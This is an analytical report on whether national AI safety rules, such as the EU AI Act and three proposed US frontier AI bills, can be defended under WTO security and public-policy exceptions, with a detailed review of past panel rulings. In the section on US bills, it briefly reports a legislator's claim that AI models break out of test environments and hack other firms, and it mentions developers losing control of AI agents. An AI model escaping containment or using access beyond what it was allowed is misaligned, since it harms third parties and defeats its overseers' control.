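The EU AI Act's national security exclusion depends on what an AI system is for, so it wouldn't stop the EU from invoking the security exception if it banned a dangerous commercial model. But a panel would also consider Article 1, which lists the Act's purposes as improving the internal market and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The EU would probably find those aims much easier to defend under the public-policy exceptions.

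### What applies in December 2026

Under the EU AI Act's original timetable, as Sekine gives it, the prohibitions applied from February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the rest was due in August 2026, with the rules for AI inside regulated products following a year later. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties through a simplification law, part of the digital omnibus package. The duties for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and border control now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products in August 2028.

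The simplification law left the duties on powerful models in place. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's rules that deal most directly with dangerous capabilities therefore already apply, while those that most resemble ordinary product law do not yet.

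Supporters argue that rules with public reasons last longer, because opponents have to answer the reasons before they can repeal the rules. The history of the EU's AI Act fits this fairly well. Changing it took a Commission proposal, a negotiation between the Parliament and the member states, and about half a year or more of public argument. By contrast, the reporting duty that President Biden imposed on developers of powerful models in October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a national-defence statute from 1950, and ended when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office.

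But the comparison is better evidence about statutes and executive orders than about safety and security. The Biden administration introduced chip export controls in 2022 on security grounds, without a new statute, and they outlasted it, though with changes. Rules seem to be better protected when more people have to agree to remove them, and a legislature can give a security rule that protection too.

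### Which parts of the Act may conflict with trade rules

Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, found that the Act's prohibitions could conflict with both the services treaty and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Her examples include the bans on AI systems that manipulate vulnerable groups and on social scoring, in which an organisation rates people by their behaviour or character and treats them worse as a result.

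These bans apply equally to European and foreign providers, so the legal problem is mainly that they are bans. Under the gambling ruling, they breach the EU's commitments if the EU has promised full market access in the sector that covers scoring services, so the case may depend on how those services are classified. Soprana's earlier doctoral thesis, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also found that the type of rule, the reasons for its design and the classification of the service all affect how tightly the services treaty constrains an AI policy.

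The exception for public morals and public order fits these bans best. The law firm Quinn Emanuel points out that the Act borrows its risk-based method from product safety and financial regulation, but defines risk mainly in terms of fundamental rights instead of physical or financial harm. A provider may not sell a social scoring system even if it works perfectly. The exception for life or health is therefore a poor defence of these bans.

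*International Trade Law and Data Ethics* (2021), a chapter in a book on AI and economic law, argues that the exceptions in services trade law can be interpreted to cover concerns about data ethics as societies' values change. It treats public morals, public order and compliance with privacy laws as the main routes, and cites a ban on facial recognition software as an extreme measure that might need one of them. The weakness of this argument is that countries disagree about data ethics. A panel would have to accept, for example, that social scoring offends European public morals even though other members tolerate it. A complainant can also more easily suspect protectionism when the moral claim is novel.

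The duties on powerful models raise fewer of these problems because they ban nothing at the outset. They could still face a discrimination claim, since most developers above the threshold are American or Chinese. The EU's best answer is that computing power is a rough sign of capability and that the threshold applies to European developers too. Foreign providers have one extra duty, to appoint an EU representative, which looks easy to defend because the Commission needs someone within reach to answer its questions.

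Sekine is more sceptical. He argues that WTO rules are not suited to governing such a new technology, which makes it hard to assess the Act under them. He adds that the Act's quality-management duties for high-risk systems could be a heavy barrier for foreign firms. If he is right, a government relying on the public-policy framing would have a respectable argument but could not predict whether it would succeed.

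### Three American bills

The United States has argued for the security exception abroad, but the frontier AI bills before its own Congress largely resemble safety regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of these bills, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

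| Bill | What it would require | Who would test | Grounds its sponsors or text give |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised version) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Catastrophic risk, which the July version measures in casualties and property damage |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Government approval before release | Independent organisations | Public safety first, with national security and the economy |
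| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, discussion draft) | Government safety standards before internal or external use | Government evaluators inside the companies | Public safety, critical infrastructure and national security together |

The FRONTIER Act is most clearly based on safety. Its July 2026 text (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The ways a model could contribute include helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so the subject overlaps with security, but the definition depends on the harm done, not on who caused it.

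Senator Schiff's reasons for regulating are more mixed. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote first about threats to safety and society and about developers losing control of AI agents, and he named national security alongside the economy and everyday life. His MONITOR Act would nonetheless work like drug approval, barring sales until a regulator agrees.

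The SAFE AI Act draft draws on both the national security and public policy framings. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), quotes her complaint that companies' models already break out of test environments and hack other firms, which is a safety failure that involves no foreign enemy. The draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, a remedy from accident law. Emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. The draft could also limit how fast developers' capabilities grow. Trade law has little bearing on that power, since a limit on research inside an American laboratory does not restrict imports or exports.

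The sponsors' statements would matter more under the public order exception than under the security exception. On the American reading, a government need only invoke security, but one that pleads public order has to show its real aim, and a complainant will search the legislative record for a different one. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Obernolte, who sponsored the July FRONTIER Act, as saying that it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and also keep the United States the global leader in AI. The second aim would help a complainant argue that the law was not really about public order.

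The permitted aims also do not cover every harm that AI safety rules address. A cyberattack that destroys $1 billion of property and injures nobody would count as a catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act, but protecting property is not on the GATT's list of aims. The government can invoke public order if the model is a service, but if the model's weights are a good, it may have to argue that its rule does not breach the GATT at all.

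Foreign models pose a harder problem for the bills. A laboratory in China is unlikely to admit US government evaluators, and the Chinese government might forbid it to. A requirement that looks neutral in Washington could then work as a ban on Chinese models, and the United States would have to explain why remote testing wouldn't be enough.

These laws are still converging in substance. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine frameworks for powerful models, including six US state bills and the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. Four duties recurred: write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the model's risks and reduce them. A developer that has done this work for California has done much of what the EU asks for, which makes each set of rules cheaper for foreign firms to follow. Britain and the US have dropped "safety"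 from the names of their AI institutes, now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but CSIS finds that safety remains at the core of the state bills.

### Do trade judges get a veto?

Supporters of the public-policy framing argue that each government chooses its own level of protection and a panel reviews only the means. This is their reply to critics who say the framing gives three trade experts the final decision on how a country protects its people. The standard authority is the 2001 asbestos ruling, in which the Appellate Body accepted that France could aim to stop the health risk altogether and did not require it to accept controlled use that would leave some workers exposed.

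A government could decide that no public chatbot may give any practical help with nerve agents, and a panel could not require it to accept a small amount of such help. The panel could still ask whether a filter on the model's answers would achieve the same result as a ban with less damage to trade.

This reply is sound in law but harder to apply to AI. Engineers could estimate how many fibres a worker would breathe under controlled use, but nobody can estimate as confidently how often users will get around a filter. A panel that prefers the filter is therefore partly deciding how much risk the country should run. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* lists judging whether a technical measure works among the hardest tasks for WTO tribunals, and recommends that the WTO draw more on other bodies' standards. That might improve the judgments, but it would also leave part of them to people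 even further removed from voters.

"Veto" is still too strong a word, because a panel cannot strike down a national law, and a government that loses can keep its measure if it accepts retaliation. A government can also make its measure harder to second-guess by stating, before any dispute, how much risk it will accept. The laws so far are vague on this. The EU requires providers to "mitigate" systemic risks without saying how far, and the July FRONTIER Act refers to "acceptable levels" of mitigation, so a panel would have to work out what level of protection the government had chosen.

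## Proposals that mix or replace the two exceptions

Some trade lawyers think neither exception suits a future danger. Yang, in *Reinterpreting WTO Law to Discipline Resilient Trade*, makes this argument about restrictions that guard against shortages of fuel, chips or food. A future threat is rarely urgent enough to count as an emergency, so it fits the security exception badly. If panels stretched "emergency" to cover it, protectionist measures would get through too, because the security exception has no opening condition to stop them. Under the public-policy exceptions, a panel would have to judge a risk it cannot observe, and Yang thinks trade judges lack the local knowledge and political standing to do that.

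His argument applies well to a large-scale loss of control over AI, which nobody can measure in advance. It applies less well to capabilities that a laboratory can test, because a panel could review the results. The alternatives below either change who judges necessity or drop that judgment and make the restricting state pay.

### State-decided public-policy clauses

The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP) already mixes the two exceptions in its rules on data. In the Australian foreign ministry's copy of the chapter (DFAT, *Electronic Commerce*), Article 12.14 bars a government from requiring firms to keep their computers on its territory in order to do business there, and Article 12.15 bars it from stopping firms sending business data abroad. A government may depart from either rule with a measure that it "considers necessary to achieve a legitimate public policy objective",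 and footnotes add that this necessity "shall be decided by the implementing Party". This wording is self-judging, like that of the security exception, but the measure must also meet an opening condition like that of the public-policy exceptions.

Other agreements are stricter. *Selected provisions* (2023), from the NUS Centre for International Law, sets three data clauses side by side. The Pacific pact's clause allows no restrictions "greater than are required" for the objective, and the clause in the US–Japan digital trade agreement allows none greater than are "necessary".

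Suppose South Korea stopped local companies from sending customers' data to a Chinese chatbot because the chatbot helps users write malware. Under the RCEP clause, South Korea would not have to explain why a filter would not be enough. China could still object that South Korea lets companies send the same data to equally capable chatbots from elsewhere. This looks like a sensible way to divide decisions about AI, because a government knows best how much risk its people will accept, while outsiders are better placed to notice favouritism.

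The clause has three weaknesses:

- It excuses only breaches of the data rules. If South Korea banned the chatbot completely, it would also have to satisfy the services chapter, which has its own exceptions.
- The security measures that RCEP puts beyond dispute have no opening condition, so a government accused of favouritism could simply relabel its measure.
- Nobody can enforce the opening condition. Article 12.17 sends disagreements to consultations and then to a joint committee, and rules out the pact's ordinary dispute settlement.

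*Opportunities and Challenges for ASEAN and East Asia from the RCEP* describes the outcome as a compromise between powerful states with different positions on data. According to The Diplomat (2022), disappointed observers think the rules do too little to stop governments from forcing companies to store data locally. The best reply is that the parties must reconsider enforcement at the pact's general review, due in 2027, and that panels would then hear disputes between the members that agree to this. The same clause in an agreement with working panels would test the idea much better.

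### Carve-outs for source code

Some digital trade agreements exclude certain official demands for source code from their rules, so a government needs no exception to justify those demands. The source-code rule in the *UK-Australia Free Trade Agreement* does not apply to information that a government holds or processes, or to measures related to that information. The digital chapter of the *UK-India CETA* does not cover government procurement, so it does not limit what a government may require of the AI systems it buys.

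Neither carve-out would justify compulsory testing of every model on the market. The EU's agreement with New Zealand, in force since 2024, gives regulators more access to source code. A regulator or certification body may see the code before or after a product goes on sale, to check that the product complies with the law. A state laboratory could therefore read a developer's training code as part of a standing approval scheme. Such a scheme is difficult to fit into the USMCA's wording about a "specific" investigation.

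Developers object that giving regulators their code makes it easier to steal. Agreements of this kind usually require safeguards against disclosure, but these work only if the regulator's own security is good. The carve-outs also don't cover bans or export controls.

Clauses that mention AI by name protect governments even less. Li and Tanita (2025), in *AI-Related Disciplines*, compared the five trade agreements that had such clauses and found the clauses short (150 to 350 words) and softly worded. None defines AI. They encourage governments to cooperate and to consider international principles, but they give a state no defence if it restricts trade.

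### Writing the law first

Yang's own solution uses the existing public-policy exception for measures that enforce a state's own laws. He would have a government proceed in four steps:

1. Its legislature or executive adopts a law with enforceable duties. A statement of policy goals is not enough.
2. The law itself complies with WTO rules, so it cannot discriminate.
3. The government takes a separate trade measure to enforce the law.
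4. If another state complains, a panel asks whether the measure is necessary for that purpose and then applies the opening condition.

Suppose a country requires every developer, local or foreign, to let a state laboratory test whether its model helps users make pathogens. If a foreign developer refuses and the government bans its model, a panel would ask whether the requirement existed before the ban, whether it also applied to local developers, and whether a milder penalty would have made the developer comply. The panel would not have to estimate the chance of an attack, because the law itself is evidence that the government takes the danger seriously.

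A government with an obedient parliament could quickly pass such a law as a pretext. Yang replies that passing a law makes a government specify and deliberate about the threat, and that the necessity test and the opening condition still apply. The requirement has also had some effect in practice. In 2022, arbitrators rejected a Turkish defence of this kind because the measure, which favoured locally made medicines, did not serve to enforce the drug safety laws that Turkey cited.

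The approach suits testing and bans based on it, but not chip export controls. A law that forbids sales only to certain foreign countries is itself the trade restriction, so it cannot also be the WTO-consistent law that the restriction enforces. A state that wants to limit trade with countries outside an AI safety agreement would have a similar problem, because it would have to point to a duty in its own law, not just to the agreement.

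Yang's proposal needs no new treaty text, only a panel that accepts his reading of the exception. He considers it impractical to expect WTO members to negotiate rules on the subject.

### Paying instead of proving

Other proposals would stop panels from judging security measures but would give the countries that lose trade an immediate remedy. Maruyama and Wolff (2023) set out the most developed version in *Saving the WTO from the national security exception*. Both are former general counsels of the US trade office, and Wolff was also a deputy director-general of the WTO. They accept the American view that governments will ignore rulings against their security measures, but they think governments will overuse the exception if they face no consequences for using it.

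They add that review can give governments a reason to escalate. They suggest that the panel in the Hong Kong labelling case might have ruled for the United States if Washington had declared a state of hostilities with China. A government that wanted to defend an AI ban would have a similar reason to describe its relations with the developer's home country as a crisis.

Their evidence that the GATT's drafters intended this arrangement comes from a meeting in Geneva on 24 July 1947. John Leddy, the American delegate, said that nobody could challenge a security measure as a violation, but that a country it harmed could still seek "redress of some kind". That describes a non-violation complaint fairly well, and a working party repeated the idea in January 1948. The same records show that the drafters worried about abuse, and WTO panels have cited those records to support reviewing security claims.

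The Biden administration made a similar proposal in December 2024, although the March 2026 version leaves out its compensation terms. IELP Blog's *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024) reproduces the main terms of the December proposal. A non-violation complaint suits the purpose because the losing state does not have to withdraw its measure. The table compares the US plan with the more automatic of two versions that Maruyama and Wolff describe.

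| | Maruyama and Wolff | United States, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the security claim | None | None; the complainant agrees not to challenge it |
| Opening move | Talks on compensation, for about 60 days | A non-violation complaint, which the other side agrees not to contest |
| Who sets the amount | The harmed country, subject to a later ruling if its response seems excessive | An arbitrator, in advance |
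| Retaliating earlier | Not allowed while the talks last | Releases the other side from its promise not to contest |
| What the harmed country may do | Withdraw equivalent trade concessions | Suspend tariff concessions of equal value |

In their other version, a panel would have 60 days to make a preliminary finding on the trade damage. They also considered letting states opt out of security disputes altogether if those states gave up the right to bring them, but rejected this because injured countries might retaliate without limit.

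The rule against early retaliation could matter for chips. If China challenged American export controls and an arbitrator treated China's limits on gallium as countermeasures, the United States could contest China's claim after all.

### A worked example

Suppose Canada bans a British model because it helps users attack power grids. The ban ends the developer's Canadian sales of $400 million a year, and an arbitrator sets the annual loss at that amount. Britain then chooses to tax a group of Canadian goods that it imports for $1 billion a year. If each percentage point of tariff reduces those imports by 1.6 per cent, a 25 per cent tariff reduces them by 40 per cent, or $400 million. Canada keeps its ban and Britain keeps its tariff, but nobody rules on whether the model was dangerous.

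Governments already do something like this without the rules. Lester and Zhu (2019), in *A Proposal for “Rebalancing” to Deal with “National Security” Trade Restrictions*, report that the US metal tariffs of 2018 covered about $44.9 billion of imports. Canada retaliated against roughly $12 billion of American goods, Mexico against $3.7 billion, the European Union against $2.9 billion and China against $2.5 billion. These governments did not wait for a ruling and treated the American tariffs as safeguards, a type of temporary import restriction to which other countries can respond quickly.

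Maruyama and Wolff expect that a certain and immediate cost would deter weak security claims. The events of 2018 only weakly support this, since the United States kept most of the tariffs for years despite the retaliation.

Compensation of this kind favours large economies. If the banned model came from a country that imported only $300 million of Canadian goods a year, that country could stop every shipment and still fall short of $400 million, and doing so would hurt its own consumers. Maruyama and Wolff do not address this problem. They do argue that a government abusing the exception would face many trading partners at once, which partly answers the problem for a measure that affects every trading partner, like the metal tariffs, but not for a ban aimed at one small country's developer.

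Lost trade in AI is also hard to value. If the British developer's sales were doubling every year, the $400 million would soon be out of date, because without the ban it would have sold $1.6 billion in the second year. Banning a model that anyone can download for free would cause almost no lost sales. Losses from export controls are even harder to value, because WTO arbitrators normally count the complaining country's lost exports, and a country that cannot buy chips has not lost any. Maruyama and Wolff's wording would also cover harm to a country's imports, but someone would still have to estimate the value of AI systems that the country never built. Supporters can reply that arbitrators estimate hypothetical trade all the time, and that governments can argue about an amount more calmly than about whether another country's fears are genuine.

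For AI safety, the most serious objection is that a state would owe the same compensation for blocking a truly dangerous model as for protecting a local company. Under the public-policy exceptions, a state that proves its case owes nothing. If members adopted one of these plans, a government defending a ban could use the security framing and certainly owe compensation, or use the public-policy framing and possibly owe nothing. The security framing seems reasonable for an urgent ban based on weak evidence, but not for a ban supported by good test results.

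Simon Lester, who proposed rebalancing together with Huan Zhu, wrote on the IELP Blog that the American plan seemed to address his main worries, namely that non-violation complaints are hard to win and may bring a weaker remedy. But he asked whether the United States was ready for all the arbitrations that its own security measures would cause.

These plans also need wide agreement. The American one depended on an authoritative interpretation, and IELP Blog's *New Paper on WTO Security Exception* (2023) quotes four trade lawyers who thought it might be unwise to press members to accept an "erroneous interpretation" before dispute settlement could be repaired. *WTO set for dispute system reform talks with Trump after deadline passes* (Palmer, 2024) reports that members missed their deadline for a wider reform that same December. Maruyama and Wolff suggest that willing members could instead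 declare that they accept rebalancing, or join a side arrangement modelled on the MPIA, without amending any treaty. This would not help much with AI chips unless the United States joined.

### Temporary restrictions

Ordinary WTO safeguards let a state temporarily restrict imports when a surge in imports injures a domestic industry. *Designing an Economic Security Safeguards Mechanism to Reform the WTO Security Exception*, by the trade law scholar Mona Pinchis-Paulsen on the IELP Blog, proposes a version based on risk instead of injury. Governments would share information about future dangers and agree on how to assess them. The standard for restricting trade would be high when a risk was uncertain, and more lenient for vital products where the harm could be severe. Each restriction would have a time limit and could depend on a plan to correct the underlying problem.

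A government could use this to ban a foreign model that is unusually good at finding flaws in the software that runs water systems. The ban might last a year, while utilities repair their software under a published plan. The deadline would make it harder to turn a safety measure into permanent protection for a local rival.

Pinchis-Paulsen acknowledges that governments may struggle to show the causal chain behind a risk. She proposes that they coordinate their forecasting and borrow an OECD framework that rates risks by likelihood and impact. This might work for her main concern, dependence on a single supplier, because trade data can reveal it. It suits a model that helps people make pathogens less well, because that danger may not have shrunk when the time limit runs out. WTO members would also have to negotiate the mechanism from scratch.

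### A committee on security measures

*A Proposal for a Committee on National Security at the WTO* (Lester and Manak, 2020) calls for a permanent body where members would notify security measures, question one another about them and write guidelines. A member could raise a measure even if no government had formally invoked the security exception. Members could talk off the record in a closed technical group, and the committee would oversee rebalancing. Lester and Manak would apply rebalancing only to some measures, such as new ones that upset the existing bargain, because covering every security measure would overwhelm the system.

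If the United States tightened its licences for AI chips, Malaysia could ask in the committee which data centres the rule covered and whether security inspections would qualify them for an exemption. It could also find out which other countries had the same problem. Lester and Manak argue that the WTO's existing committees are particularly useful to small members, which cannot always afford to send officials from capital to capital.

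The committee could not order anyone to change a measure. Lester and Manak acknowledge that, according to some researchers, existing committees change national rules only at the margins, though others credit these committees with settling disagreements before they become disputes. Governments would also be reluctant to discuss intelligence about AI with rivals in the room, even off the record.

The General Council could create the committee without amending a treaty, but the United States, which does not want the WTO to discuss economic security, could block it.

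## How far panels have reviewed security claims

The compensation plans and the American request to end review both respond to a small number of rulings. No panel interpreted the security exception until 2019, more than seventy years after governments signed the GATT. When the United States banned trade with Nicaragua in 1985, it agreed to a panel only on condition that the panel did not judge whether the exception applied. Between 2019 and 2022, panels issued seven reports on governments that invoked national security. Russia won, Saudi Arabia won in part, and the United States lost all five of its cases, four of them over the same metal tariffs. Two more reports in 2023 covered countries that had retaliated against those tariffs.

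### Russia's transit restrictions

In 2014 a new Ukrainian government turned away from a Russian-led trade bloc and signed an association agreement with the European Union. Russia annexed Crimea, and fighting began in eastern Ukraine. Russia then restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. From 2016, lorries and trains had to enter through Belarus and pass fixed control points with identification seals and registration cards, and Russia barred some goods entirely. Ukraine complained that these restrictions broke the GATT's promise of free transit. Russia argued that a panel could not review anything a state did under the security exception, and it did not try to show that it had kept the promise.

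In the extracts that Weiler and colleagues reprint, the panel set out three ways to read the words "which it considers". They might cover only whether a measure is necessary, or also what a state's essential security interests are. On the widest reading, which was Russia's, they would cover the listed circumstances too. The panel rejected the widest reading for several reasons:

- As Ukraine had argued, the list would have no purpose if each state decided for itself whether it met the conditions.
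- Outsiders can verify whether there is a war or whether a shipment contains arms. They can also verify timing, since the emergency clause covers only measures that a state takes during the emergency.
- Governments joined the WTO to make trade secure and predictable. A promise that a state can cancel by its own declaration does neither.

The panel also studied records from 1947, when the American delegation argued internally about how much to leave to each state's own judgment. One delegate thought it "far better to abandon all work on the Charter" (the planned trade charter) than to let governments escape it on a pretext of security. The delegation voted for outside review of everything except whether a measure was necessary. Later that month, an American delegate told the other governments that an exception for any security interest "would permit anything under the sun".

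These records are hard to reconcile with the United States' claim that it has read the clause as wholly self-judging since the GATT was negotiated. But they support part of that claim, because the same delegate said that nobody could deny a state at war the right to decide what its security interests were.

The panel defined an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes qualify only if they also give rise to defence or military interests, or to an interest in maintaining law and public order. The situation between Russia and Ukraine clearly qualified. The UN General Assembly had recognised that it involved armed conflict, and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. The panel did not consider who was responsible, so Russia could rely on an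 emergency it had done much to create.

The panel held that "essential security interests" concern a state's most basic functions, such as protecting its territory and people from outside threats and keeping law and order at home. Each state may generally define these interests for itself, but international law obliges it to do so in good faith. A government may not relabel a commercial interest as security if it had agreed to open that interest to trade.

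In practice, good faith requires a state to describe its security interest clearly enough for a panel to believe it is genuine, and to choose a measure that could plausibly protect that interest. A state at war needs to explain very little, because the threat is obvious. The further the situation is from armed conflict or a collapse of public order, the more specifically a state has to describe its interest.

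In its dispute with Ukraine, Russia gave the panel almost no explanation of its security claim. It put a "hypothetical question" about a state whose neighbour suffers unrest, loses control of its border and imposes sanctions, then pointed to a paragraph in one of Ukraine's own trade documents to show that the situation was real. The panel called this "minimally satisfactory" because there was an armed conflict next to the border. It then asked whether the restrictions were so remote from the emergency that Russia could not plausibly have adopted them to protect itself, and found that they were not. The panel left Russia to decide whether the restrictions were necessary, and did not consider whether milder ones would have worked.

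Neither side appealed, and members adopted the report on 26 April 2019. Russia and Ukraine both welcomed the panel's reading of the exception. The United States objected that the panel had made Russia's case for it, since Russia had offered no real defence. That criticism seems fair, but the panel's leniency shows that a state can win without disclosing secrets, at least when the conflict is public knowledge.

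### Saudi Arabia and the pirate broadcaster

Saudi Arabia cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar on 5 June 2017, accusing it of supporting terrorism, and several other states did the same. That August, a service called beoutQ began broadcasting pirated coverage from beIN, a Qatari sports and entertainment company. Qatar's two main complaints under the WTO's intellectual-property treaty were that Saudi measures against showing sympathy for Qatar had deterred local lawyers from representing beIN, and that the Saudi authorities had not prosecuted beoutQ. Saudi Arabia refused to deal with Qatar even during the case, so the panel had the parties communicate through WTO staff.

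The panel turned the 2019 reasoning into four questions, which both governments broadly accepted:

1. Was there a war or other emergency in international relations?
2. Did the state act during that emergency?
3. Has the state described its essential security interests clearly enough for a panel to judge whether the measure is linked to them?
4. Is the measure so remote from the emergency that the state could not plausibly have considered it necessary?

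Qatar objected to the first step because, in its view, Saudi Arabia was using its own decision to cut ties as proof of the emergency that justified cutting them. Japan called this kind of argument circular. The panel accepted that breaking off all relations can be strong evidence of an emergency, but it relied on several facts together, including the actions of other states and the repeated accusations of terrorism. It took no position on whether the accusations were true. The other facts only partly answer the objection, because the accusations came from the governments that had cut ties. On the third question, Saudi Arabia only had to say that it was protecting itself from terrorism and extremism.

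The panel accepted the security defence for only one of the two breaches. Saudi Arabia wanted to end all contact with Qataris, and stopping Saudi lawyers from working for a Qatari company was a plausible part of that policy. Failing to prosecute beoutQ was not, because a prosecution would not have required any contact with Qataris. Other rights holders, including the European football association UEFA, had already sent evidence to the Saudi authorities. The piracy also harmed companies from countries with no part in the quarrel.

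The second finding shows that a government can fail the plausibility test even when there is a real emergency. The panel reached it without secret intelligence, by comparing the policy Saudi Arabia had announced with what its prosecutors had failed to do.

Members never adopted the report because Saudi Arabia appealed it to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear appeals. Saudi Arabia and Qatar later restored relations, and in April 2022 Qatar agreed to end the dispute.

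### The American metal tariffs

In 2018 the United States put additional duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, under a 1962 statute that lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye challenged the duties in separate cases, and panels ruled on all four on 9 December 2022.

The United States argued, mainly on economic grounds, that foreign producers had built far more steelmaking capacity than the world needed and that the resulting imports were weakening an industry it might need in a war. The panels held that an emergency can be something other than a war but must have a comparable effect on international relations. They found that excess capacity worried many governments but had not damaged relations between them to that degree.

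In the Chinese case, the panel concluded that the tariffs broke both US tariff commitments and the duty of equal treatment, and that the security exception did not excuse them (WTO, 2022). The other three panels reached the same conclusion about the exception (Third World Network).

The panels did not ask whether the United States had acted in good faith, or whether tariffs on steel from Norway, a military ally, were a plausible way to protect American security. As a result, no panel has applied the plausibility test to a measure that protects a domestic industry, although the 2019 panel seems to have designed it partly for such cases.

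### Hong Kong's labels

The second set of American measures had a clearer political motive. After China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, President Trump declared a national emergency and ended much of the territory's separate treatment under US law. Goods from Hong Kong then had to carry the label "China". *United States–Origin Marking Requirement*, a case note, explains that the panel found a breach of the equal-treatment rule for origin labels. The United States pleaded the security exception.

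The United States insisted that no panel could review its use of the security exception and at first did not say which of the listed circumstances applied. It later told the panel that its evidence fitted an emergency in international relations "most naturally". According to the WTO report of 21 December 2022, a government must identify the circumstance and prove that it exists. The panel accepted the late American answer as sufficient identification, then considered whether the United States had proved the emergency.

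The panel defined an emergency by comparing the English, French and Spanish texts of the GATT, which are equally authoritative. The English text has "emergency in international relations", the French has *grave tension internationale* and the Spanish has *grave tensión internacional*. The United States thought this supported a broad reading covering any serious tension. The panel concluded that the three texts together describe a situation of the utmost gravity, meaning a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states or other participants in international relations.

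The panel placed international relations on a scale from friendly to completely broken down. An emergency lies close to breakdown, a point most political disputes do not reach. The emergency need not be between the state that invokes the exception and the one that complains, so a war between other countries could count. As in the Saudi case, the panel assessed how bad relations had become, not who was right about the underlying events.

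The United States submitted its own laws, official reports, statements by other governments and press articles. Twenty-one governments had criticised attacks on press freedom in Hong Kong, and several had suspended extradition treaties. The European Union told the panel that there were significant signs of an emergency. The panel accepted that many governments were deeply concerned but found that relations had not broken down:

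- Hong Kong goods still paid the same American tariffs as before.
- The United States and Hong Kong still had agreements on tax, parcel delivery and air services.
- Hong Kong still took part, separately from China, in 24 international bodies.
- No government had cut diplomatic or economic ties with China or Hong Kong over these events.

The panel therefore rejected the defence without considering necessity or good faith.

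The panel treated American restraint, including a clause in a 2020 sanctions law that ruled out restrictions on imports from Hong Kong, as evidence against an emergency. Under this reasoning, a government that responds narrowly and keeps talking to the other side may find it harder to prove an emergency than one that cuts all ties. The panel could reply that states which still cooperate on trade can generally be expected to keep their trade promises. That is reasonable for a dispute between two governments, but less convincing when a state faces a serious danger while its diplomacy continues as usual.

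*If I were an Appellate Body. Post 1* (2023), a critique of the Hong Kong ruling, argues that the reports on American measures can be understood only in light of the American position that panels cannot decide such cases. The United States put most of its effort into arguing that position, so the two sets of rulings offer relatively little evidence of how a government would fare if it tried to prove an emergency.

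### Secret evidence

The United States also argued in the Hong Kong case that a state using its right to withhold sensitive information may be unable to prove an emergency, so a panel should not read the rest of the exception as requiring proof.

The panel drew the opposite conclusion. A right to withhold information makes sense only if somebody can ask for it, and on the American reading nobody could, because invoking the exception would end the inquiry. The panel added that the right seemed aimed mainly at the GATT's general duties to publish trade rules. A state with a genuine emergency that it could not document openly could cite this right to explain the gap in its evidence.

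The panel did not say what would happen if a state withheld information. A later panel might accept the state's word, look for public signs of the emergency, or hold that the state had failed to prove its case. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* notes that no panel has explicitly settled how withheld information affects review. The main facts were public in all the cases so far.

### Whether the definitions of an emergency conflict

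The Hong Kong panel said its definition differed slightly from the one in the Russian case but thought that both reflected a similar understanding. The two definitions would give the same result in most disputes, including the earlier ones, but could give different results in two situations.

If a civil war breaks out in a country whose government stays on good terms with its neighbours, and one of them closes its border to certain goods, the 2019 definition covers the situation because there is general instability next to that neighbour. The Hong Kong panel doubted that instability was the right test. Under its definition, the neighbour would have to show that relations between states, or with other participants such as international organisations, had nearly broken down.

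If a government cut all ties with another country over that country's treatment of prisoners, the situation would probably be an emergency under the 2022 definition. Under the 2019 definition, the government would also need to show a defence or public-order interest of its own. The Hong Kong panel expected most emergencies to involve military matters but did not require them to.

Later panels have more reason to follow the 2019 definition than the December 2022 rulings. WTO reports formally bind only the parties to a dispute, but later panels are expected to take adopted reports into account. Members adopted the Russian report, and both Saudi Arabia and Qatar accepted its reading. According to an AFP story carried by metaljunction, the United States appealed all five of the December 2022 rulings, so members have never adopted them. USTR's pages list China's steel case and the origin-marking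 case as pending.

As a result, the only adopted report in which a panel applied the security exception is the one that Russia won.

### The counter-duties of 2023

China and Türkiye put extra duties on American goods in 2018, before the rulings on the metal tariffs, and the United States complained to the WTO. Both defended their duties under the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards, which allows countries hurt by a safeguard to withdraw trade concessions of equal value, in some cases without winning a dispute first. They argued that the American tariffs were safeguards, even though the United States did not call them that.

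China and Türkiye both lost. The Agreement on Safeguards does not apply to measures that a government has sought, taken or maintained under another part of the GATT, and the panels found that the United States had acted under the security exception. Without the safeguards defence, the counter-duties breached tariff commitments and the rule of equal treatment. The panel in the Chinese case reported in August 2023 (WTO's *China – Additional Duties on Certain Products from the United States*), and the panel in the Turkish case reported that December. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* notes that the August ruling was the first American win in the series, after four failed attempts to justify the tariffs themselves. China and Türkiye both appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear cases.

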